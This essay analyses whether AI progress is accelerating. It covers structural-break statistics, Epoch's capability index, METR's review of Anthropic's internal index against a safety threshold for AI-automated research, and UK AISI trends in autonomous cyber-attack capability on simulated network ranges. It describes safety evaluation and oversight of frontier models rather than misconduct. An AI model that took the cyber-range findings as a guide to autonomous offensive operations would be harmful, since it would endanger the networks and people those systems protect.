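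How impressive this is depends on how the date was chosen. If someone had named April 2024 beforehand, the analyst would make only one comparison. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best will find a bend that fits fairly well even in a steady trend with some scatter, because some of the many dates will fit well by chance.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how much stricter the test has to be. He took the largest test statistic over all candidate dates and calculated how large it would get by chance. If one coefficient may change and the search skips the first and last 15% of the sample, the 5% significance threshold is nearly 9, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed beforehand. A bend in a continuous line needs a smaller correction because neighbouring dates give almost the same curve, so testing both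 adds little to testing one.

By a rough calculation, a steady trend would produce an improvement as large as Epoch's about 0.7% of the time if the date of the break were fixed in advance. Allowing for the search for a date raises this to about 4%, so the evidence for a break is still just significant at the usual 5% level. The 4% figure assumes that the 17 records are evenly spaced and that their errors are independent, and neither assumption quite holds.

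Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the approach to several breaks. The analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, and so on, each time with a threshold adjusted for the search over possible break dates. The six early records in the index suggest a slowdown before the acceleration, so testing for two breaks would be natural, but 17 records are too few to locate both with any confidence.

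Climate scientists had a similar dispute over the supposed pause in global warming between 1998 and 2012. In *Climate Change 2013*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported a warming rate of 0.05°C per decade for those years, less than half the 0.12°C per decade since 1951. However, 1998 was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. For the fifteen years starting in 1996, the rate was 0.14°C per decade, above the long-run rate.

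Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, argued that the apparent pause in warming was well within the variation expected around a steady trend since the 1970s. People had noticed the period because it looked flat, then tested it as if they had picked it at random. They also criticised fits that didn't require the trend line for the pause to meet the earlier one. Such a fit puts a jump in temperature at the start of the pause and leaves that jump out of the warming rate. Epoch's split into two kinds of model also allows a jump, but the arrival of a new kind of model is a reason to expect one.

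Data that arrive after someone has proposed a break provide a better test, because they can't have influenced the choice of date. The proposed pause in global warming failed this test when 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new temperature record. The acceleration in AI has done better so far. Epoch found its break in data that ended in December 2025. From GPT-5.2 Pro that month to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 7.4 points, or 15 points a year. The old rate would have added about 4 points over the same period. Half a year is a short window and a few points of difference could be noise, but the result doesn't need a correction for having searched for the break date.

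### Eight curves and four measures

The analysis of the April 2024 break compared a broken line only with a straight one. If progress had been accelerating gradually, a smooth upward curve would also fit better than a straight line, and there would be no particular turning point. Epoch AI's study of April 2026 therefore tested eight curves. They ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a broken line, and several curves that steepen gradually, including a quadratic and an exponential.

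It applied them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two measures that Epoch built from results on individual questions. One of these used several mathematics benchmarks, and the other used WeirdML V2.

The analysts also prepared each series in four ways, to see whether the answer depended on which models they counted. The first version kept only models that set a record on release. The second took the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on every day, and the fourth drew straight lines between successive records. The fourth version addresses the problem that a series with one point per release can make progress look faster if developers release models more often.

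To choose between the curves, the study used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the analysts fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. They then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the procedure until they reached the end of the series. This imitates real forecasting, where future scores are unknown. A flexible curve gains nothing by fitting noise in the past data, because doing so usually makes its predictions worse. The study recorded errors over several horizons but chose the six-month error in advance as its main criterion, which removed one opportunity to pick a favourable result.

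On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. To decide which curves were close to the best, Epoch left out one observation at a time, or a block of days, and checked whether the ranking changed. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

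Cross-validation doesn't remove all hindsight. Reasoning models had already pulled ahead by April 2026, so fitting separate lines for them was not a prediction. Nearly all the predictions also cover the same period, after mid-2024, so the many rounds of testing are not independent confirmations. A straight line fitted mainly to the slower years was bound to underestimate progress in every round.

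So far, the later data seem to fit a single shift to a higher, steady rate better than continuing acceleration. The record ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Under exponential or hyperbolic growth, the second rate would have been noticeably higher. However, this comparison uses only three models and covers only 21 months.

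### The exception

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. One explanation Epoch offers is that the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The other is that developers have recently concentrated their reinforcement learning on other kinds of work, so the gains may not have carried over. The three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which a computer can grade, and progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

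The other explanation is that the series is too short, with only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. On the invented index described earlier, a year of records fixed the slope only to within about 4.5 points a year. With similar scatter, a rise from 8 to 12 points a year on WeirdML V2 could easily go unnoticed, even with plenty of data afterwards. The WeirdML V2 results are therefore consistent with the acceleration being confined to tasks that developers trained for, but they can't show that it was.

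### How soon an acceleration would show

The same method might also give warning of a future acceleration, for instance if AI systems began to automate AI research. Since nobody knows the true rate of progress in real data, Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They simulated models whose ability rose at a steady rate that suddenly increased, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and estimated the abilities from those scores. They then fitted a piecewise linear trend to the frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

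With moderate noise, and if all models sped up together, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

Epoch AI's summary of the paper for a general audience reports the two-to-three-month figure and calls the detection reliable, but omits the rate of false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the method still found one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, if a real doubling occurred in one monitoring period out of ten and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues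 therefore recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation, and suggest that methods designed for repeated testing over time might do better.

Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record on the ECI appeared every 53 days on average, so two or three months contain only one or two records, and one unusually good model can look like a new trend. On the real data, the paper found a break in April 2024, when the rate increased 1.95-fold. This is just below the paper's threshold of a doubling, so the only acceleration in the data would not have triggered the alarm.

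### One acceleration or a shared artefact

Epoch treats the similar change in METR's time horizon as support for its own result, but that support would be weak if the same measurement flaw had caused the change in both series. Ho and colleagues report that a model's estimated ability predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This correlation doesn't rule out a shared flaw, because both quantities rise with the release date, and any two measures that do so will correlate strongly even if one of them is distorted.

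METR's tasks are not among the paper's 38 benchmarks, and METR's scale comes from human working time, whereas Epoch's comes from the pattern of scores across models. The uneven difficulty that Fithian found in METR's tasks and METR's curve-fitting mistake therefore can't have distorted the ECI, and a wrong date in Epoch's table can't affect METR's results. Unless the two series share some other flaw, separate errors would have to coincide to produce an acceleration in both in the same year.

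Epoch's mathematics index, the third measure to show acceleration, adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because the ECI includes all the benchmarks it uses (FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a set of mock competition problems). The ECI also relies partly on scores that developers publish themselves, although the paper's check for selective reporting found no statistically significant effect.

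Both series rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check. If training on such tasks improved models more on those tasks than on other work, both series would speed up even if progress on other work had not. The scores would correctly reflect the models' improvement, but it would be a mistake to read them as a measure of general ability, and agreement between the two series can't rule out that mistake.

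Reasoning models also use more computation per answer, and this computation grew at the same time as progress accelerated. When a model has results under several settings, Ho and colleagues use the best one. Epoch's data from December 2025 list GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting and Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for thinking. GPT-4 had no comparable setting. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from using more computation per question, and measuring how much would require a series that holds this computation constant.

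## Anthropic's rate of progress, measured on Anthropic's data

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so the slope of the trend line has practical consequences for the company. Anthropic measures the slope on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, which draws on internal benchmarks and can include unreleased models. In the spring of 2026, it reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the slope had risen 1.86-fold if the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28-fold if it was placed at Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The next Opus model, 4.7, was on the old trend line.

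### One high score and two slopes

The two ratios describe nearly the same gain, but they differ in how long Anthropic took to make it. Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview are about four and a half months apart, and at 1.86 times the old rate, that period yields as much progress as 8.4 months at the old rate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are about two months apart, and at 4.28 times the old rate, that period yields as much as 8.6 months.

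Both ratios are based on very little data. If the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so its score alone determines the slope and no data remain to estimate the error. A break at Opus 4.5 adds only one more model. On the invented index described earlier, even four records in six months left the rate very uncertain.

So few points also can't distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose that one unusually strong model puts a developer J months ahead of its old trend, and that progress then continues at the old rate. An analyst who draws a line from the break to the latest record, T months later, will find

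apparent rise in slope = 1 + J/T

On the first fit, Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the old trend, with 8.4 months of progress at the old rate in 4.5 months. If that was a one-off jump, the rate of progress would appear to be 1.9 times the old rate after four and a half months, 1.3 times after a year and 1.2 times after two years. If the rate had doubled, it would stay at twice the old rate. In April 2026 the two cases looked almost identical, and only results from later models could distinguish them.

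Opus 4.7 was the first of these, and its score is what we would expect if the jump was a one-off. But it scored below Mythos Preview, so it doesn't appear in a frontier series. On the same index, an analyst who follows the Opus models sees a steady trend with no acceleration, while one who follows Anthropic's record scores sees a steep rise followed by a gap.

### METR's estimate over a full year

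By the autumn there were more models and a longer window. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its researchers. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a more cautious overall judgement, most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

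The second range is wider because it includes doubts about the index itself, which no confidence interval covers. The baseline METR compared Anthropic with starts in March 2024, about when Epoch's index began rising faster, so any doubling comes on top of that year's acceleration.

METR's figure makes a single jump much less likely. After twelve months of growth at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic is about 11 months ahead of the old trend, up from about four months when Mythos Preview appeared. The additional seven months have to come from later models. Those models are also a fairer test of the break than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic proposed the break before those models existed.

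According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report, whose training finished between July and October. These models matter most to the result because they are why METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7, but most readers can't see them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue for a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

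An unreleased model is harder to place on a time axis because it has no release date. Developers usually test a finished model for weeks or months before releasing it, so if the older models are dated by release and the newest by the end of training, the line becomes too steep at its recent end. With a delay of two months, a true ratio of 1.6 would appear as 1.9. The comparison is fair only if all the models are dated the same way.

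Two further objections both arrive at a figure of 1.4, but for different reasons. The first comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, that such runs usually bring a one-off gain, and that progress without this gain is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over twelve months, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 equals six months of progress at the old rate. That is more than the four-month lead from the first Mythos fit and slightly less than the six-and-a-half-month lead from the second, so Ord's correction is plausible in size, though it still leaves an acceleration.

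METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but Ord could still be right. If a company trains several models of similar size and then a much larger one, its compute may follow its long-run trend while its scores stay flat and then jump. A window that begins shortly before the jump will show an acceleration, even though neither compute nor research has sped up.

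The other 1.4 is METR's own result when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If Anthropic and the field are now improving at the same pace, the two ratios imply that Anthropic's earlier rate was about a quarter below the field's. Some of its acceleration would then be catching up.

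Epoch's public index fits this account fairly well. Its record score rose at almost the same rate before and after GPT-5, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the series ends before the three unreleased models, so it can't show what happened in the months that raised METR's estimate. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result himself with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that he was convinced.

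METR also varied its methods, benchmarks and selection of models. Rodriguez says progress was about twice as fast in almost every version, while Bot Mutiny gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9 times. Both can be accurate if the extremes come from a few unusual choices. The evidence for some acceleration on the AECI is therefore strong, but the evidence for a doubling is much weaker because a factor of two lies near the middle of every range METR gives.

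### Total acceleration and AI's share of it

A company's progress can speed up because it hires more researchers, buys more data or has a good idea, none of which would mean that AI is improving itself. The policy therefore has two conditions, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises from the version in force since July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

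METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the total rate is 1.9 to 2 times the old one, 80% of the increase corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 to 1.8 times, so on METR's central figures AI alone had not doubled the pace.

This brings METR closer to Anthropic than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI and, according to thezvi, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A contribution of 1.7 or 1.8 is compatible with both statements.

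Whether Anthropic meets the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. METR's central estimate falls short if AI alone must double the rate of progress. If total progress must double and AI must be the plausible main cause, a doubling that is 80% due to AI would probably qualify. Cotra reads the policy this second way and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Her conclusion also depends on the baseline. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average rate over 19 months. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's growth rate was unusually low between 2023 and 2025. If the fastest sustained rate had been 20% higher than the average, METR's ratio of 1.9 would drop to 1.6.

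The evidence for AI's share of the acceleration is hard to judge from outside. Rodriguez points to timing, since the acceleration seems to start around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This is weaker support than it seems, because METR thinks other causes also mattered a great deal in that period. A better argument is that a hiring spree or a single discovery might have started the acceleration but would not have sustained it for a year. The parts that Anthropic removed include METR's detailed reasons for the 80% figure.

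### What the staff surveys can establish

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than a doubling. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is twice the gain staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Cotra shows why a figure of this size need not conflict with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by more than twice as fast to double the total:

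required speed-up in algorithms = (2 − s)/(1 − s)

Algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 if a third of earlier progress came from compute, and by a factor of 3 if half did. Both figures fall within the range of 2 to 3 that Cotra uses to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

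The match between 10 and 12 offers limited reassurance because the model is very sensitive to errors in the survey. Before accounting for the increasing difficulty of discoveries, a 12-fold gain in labour implies overall progress at 2.2 to 2.6 times the old rate. If employees overestimate their gains by a factor of three, the true gain is fourfold and overall progress is only 1.5 to 1.7 times the old rate. That error would move the result from above the threshold to below it.

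There are good reasons to expect large errors. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. That part relied partly on an internal staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier work on how badly people calibrate such estimates. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

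METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model. Readers could not reproduce much of the original argument because it relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and the survey, as METR noted in its updated review.

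The later polls have some of the same weaknesses. They were informal, and the people who use the newest internal model most may be those who find it most helpful. Researchers may also count work they would not have done without AI. One told METR that colleagues could now "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This may well produce discoveries, but it doesn't make each hour of work ten times as productive. METR describes the self-reports as difficult to interpret.

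### An index of who leads the work

In September, Anthropic published another measure, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so it could classify far more tasks than people could read. But both the work and the models rating it come from Anthropic and may change together. If a newer Claude model is more likely to rate the same work as led by Claude, the index will rise even if the work has not changed. Anthropic could test for this by having one fixed model rate the work from both months, and by having people rate a random sample without knowing its date.

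The index measures the share of work led by Claude, so even perfect ratings wouldn't make it a measure of speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people spent the time saved on the rest, their output would rise by a factor of only 1.35. Anthropic staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assistance, which the index doesn't capture. Research could therefore be much faster even if the index is low, and a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research up despite a high index.

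Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to full automation by the end of that year. These dates depend strongly on the assumed curve, and two values six months apart are too few to establish which curve is right. A straight line through the two values, 1% and 26% of work, reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same values reaches 50% before the end of October 2026.

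### What Anthropic controlled

Anthropic made most of the choices that METR's estimate depends on. It designed the AECI, chose the internal benchmarks and ran the models on them. METR could see sample tasks and model answers as well as the scores. It also saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and the code that staff and models produced. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

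METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR worked most closely with two employees whom it considered Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject. Working with them surely improved the analysis, but it also meant that METR learned about the data mainly from people who had already formed a view of it.

Control over the choice of benchmarks matters even if every score is correct. The AECI also concentrates on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade and that developers can train for. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to such tasks. METR also gives reasons why the acceleration might be underestimated. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and growth in the AECI has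 sometimes understated the growth in real effects. In mathematics, for example, scores have not accelerated much even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

Anthropic could redact METR's assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted parts. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version lists which kinds of important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

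Formal rights alone don't predict how much a company will remove from a review. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under stricter terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, that review was much less thorough and used only the company's internal risk report. A company has less to protect when an outside evaluator has such limited access.

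Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a fuller defence, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable for evidence about what drives the speed-up, but less convincing for evidence about how large it is, unless the numbers would reveal the methods.

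Anthropic also had interests beyond safety. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and rapid progress may attract investors. But crossing a safety threshold brings obligations. These interests conflict, so they don't establish the direction of any bias.

Outsiders can compare the published AECI results with other public data, as Tadepalli did. They can't examine METR's full reasoning about AI's share, or its analysis of whether shortages of compute, data or ideas will slow progress. METR found no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times as it received more information. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement on questions where its own staff disagreed, and METR concedes that they have to rely on it more than they should.

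Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic removed, not on the test scores that it left in. If he is right, Ord's objection weakens the published case more than METR's full case, but outsiders cannot confirm that the removed evidence would survive a similar objection. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now thinks he was seriously wrong. His change of mind reflects his trust in METR rather than a second measurement.

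### From "less than two" to a threshold met

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page public document that kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because the best tests based on set tasks had become saturated. This left the argument more dependent on the estimated rate of progress, so the wording of that one estimate can matter a lot.

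In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

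The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. If we treat METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability range, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is close to even. "Less than two" is correct for 1.97, but a reader would reasonably take it to mean about 1.5, still some way below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

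In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk is still low.

Anthropic's own position changed within days of METR's publication. In an early November amendment to its share-sale prospectus, it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly. On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.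 The next day, in a second amendment, it announced that it had met the threshold.

Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) points out that both statements can be true. The system card assesses one model, whereas the amendment rests on the company's overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The policy allows this because it requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling. The determination therefore doesn't settle whether the measured ratio is above or below 2. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress in the following weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

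## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, writes its own tests and runs them on models from competing developers, whereas Anthropic designed the index behind its own rate of progress. One AISI series tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

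### Two estimates, two windows

AISI uses METR's time horizon but focuses on the 80% success rate. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The tasks come from AISI's "narrow cyber suite", which consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. The suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours.

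The 8-month figure also appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The two estimates differ in more than a few months of new models:

| | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| Success rate | 50% and 80% | 80% |
| Start of the window | early 2023, in the published chart | late 2024 |
| Human working times | expert estimates | measured for over a third of tasks, estimated for the rest |

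The starting date alone could explain much of the change, since METR's doubling time also shortened when its window began later. A separate cyber series by the firm Lyptus Research shows a similar pattern, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The older estimate is also biased toward slower progress. For some models from before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted its score at the original release date, so those early scores are too high for their dates. AISI therefore called the 8-month estimate an upper bound.

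In most of the tests for the *Trends Report*, each model attempted every task ten times, while AISI's later results for recent models usually use five attempts. For the time horizons, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but recent models gain the most from higher token limits, so the series probably understates how fast the best achievable performance is growing. How much a model can do with a fixed number of tokens also depends on its agent software. In one earlier test, improved software reached the same 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the earlier version needed.

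### How hard the newest models pull

AISI says only that it fitted its trend to a small number of models. In a short series, the points at either end have the most influence on the slope. When a new model arrives, the slope changes by

change in slope = e(t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where e is the new model's distance from the old line, t is its date, and t̄ and the sum cover all the models, including the new one. Suppose eight models have appeared at two-month intervals, with a fitted doubling time of 4.7 months. If a ninth appears two months later with a horizon four times as long as the line predicts, the doubling time drops to 3.6 months. If two such models appear in the same month, it drops to 3.2. A model equally far above the line but in the middle of the window would leave the slope unchanged.

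The oldest models have similar leverage, but the newest scores are usually the least certain. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five on every attempt, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. A perfect score on six tasks still leaves a model's true success rate uncertain, because a model able to do only 80% of all such tasks would pass six randomly chosen ones about a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts at the same six tasks don't reduce this uncertainty.

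AISI checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the February trend. But the check covers only the models before Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how much the estimate would change if the two newest models were included.

As with Anthropic's index, an outlier should count as a change of trend only if later models keep pulling away from the old line. In the example, if the doubling time had really fallen from 4.7 to 3.2 months, the gap between time horizons and the old line would widen by about 0.6 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.5, over the next six months. The usual error in a single time horizon is larger than that, so even six more months of data might not settle the question.

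Other benchmarks can at least show whether the jump was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models, which come from different developers, therefore seem to have been ahead of the trend. However, the index is only partly independent because it includes AISI's own tests, and it doesn't show how the next models would perform.

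### The comparison with METR

AISI supported its estimate by fitting a trend to METR's 80% time horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, close to its estimate of 4.7 months. METR's own published doubling time for models since 2024 is shorter, at 89 days (2.9 months). That figure is based on 50% time horizons, which may grow at a different rate. It also starts from an earlier date and uses results from before METR's March correction.

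The doubling times of 4.2 and 4.7 months don't measure the same thing either. METR's tasks cover software engineering more broadly, AISI imposes its own token limit, and the two organisations tested somewhat different models. The similarity of the two figures is some evidence that progress was fast in both fields, but it can't confirm the length of the cyber horizon at any date, because two horizons can double at the same pace while one is ten times as long as the other.

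Mythos Preview was far above AISI's cyber trend but shortened the doubling time in METR's data by only 0.2 months. If it had the same leverage as a ninth model in the example, it was about a third of a doubling above METR's trend. The jump may have been larger in cybersecurity than in software generally, although both sets of tasks were near the limit of the capability they could measure.

### Three runs in ten, then six

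AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. It doesn't estimate time horizons from them because it had only two as of May. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and gives models up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the limit on the shorter tasks.

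In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed this range in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model, an apparent doubling within weeks.

This evidence is weak. The earlier version completed 3 of its 10 runs and the later version completed 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the nine completions would be split at least this unevenly 37% of the time by chance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37). The 95% interval for the true completion rate runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one. The later version would have needed 9 completions out of 10 to differ significantly from the earlier version's 3.

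If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 45 runs would cost around $3,800. Even a modest budget would cover more than ten runs of a cheap enough model.

The two versions may differ in ability despite the high p-value. The newer one also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, whereas Epoch AI lists 0 of 10 for every other model. An exact test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive. Epoch AI's index also places the newer version well ahead of GPT-5.5 and the early version close to it. AISI's May post reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) reports 2 of 10 from an earlier evaluation, a difference too small to interpret.

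The comparison with older models is much more informative. No model had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, which did so in three of its ten runs. The six earlier models that AISI ran with the full token budget made a combined 40 attempts. If all the models had been equally likely to finish, all three completions would fall among Mythos Preview's runs only 0.6% of the time. Pooling six different models is crude, and comparing Mythos Preview only with Opus 4.6, which completed none of its ten runs, gives a p-value of 0.21. But Mythos Preview also got further on average, completing 22 steps compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

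A first completion can exaggerate how suddenly ability improved. If a model had the same independent chance of success at each of the range's 32 steps, raising that chance from 90% to 96% would raise the completion rate from 3% to 27%. This is only an illustration, because real models tend to get stuck at particular steps, but it fits the results on shorter tasks. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview was broadly comparable to its competitors on isolated tasks and stood out mainly on the range.

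### Harder ranges after May

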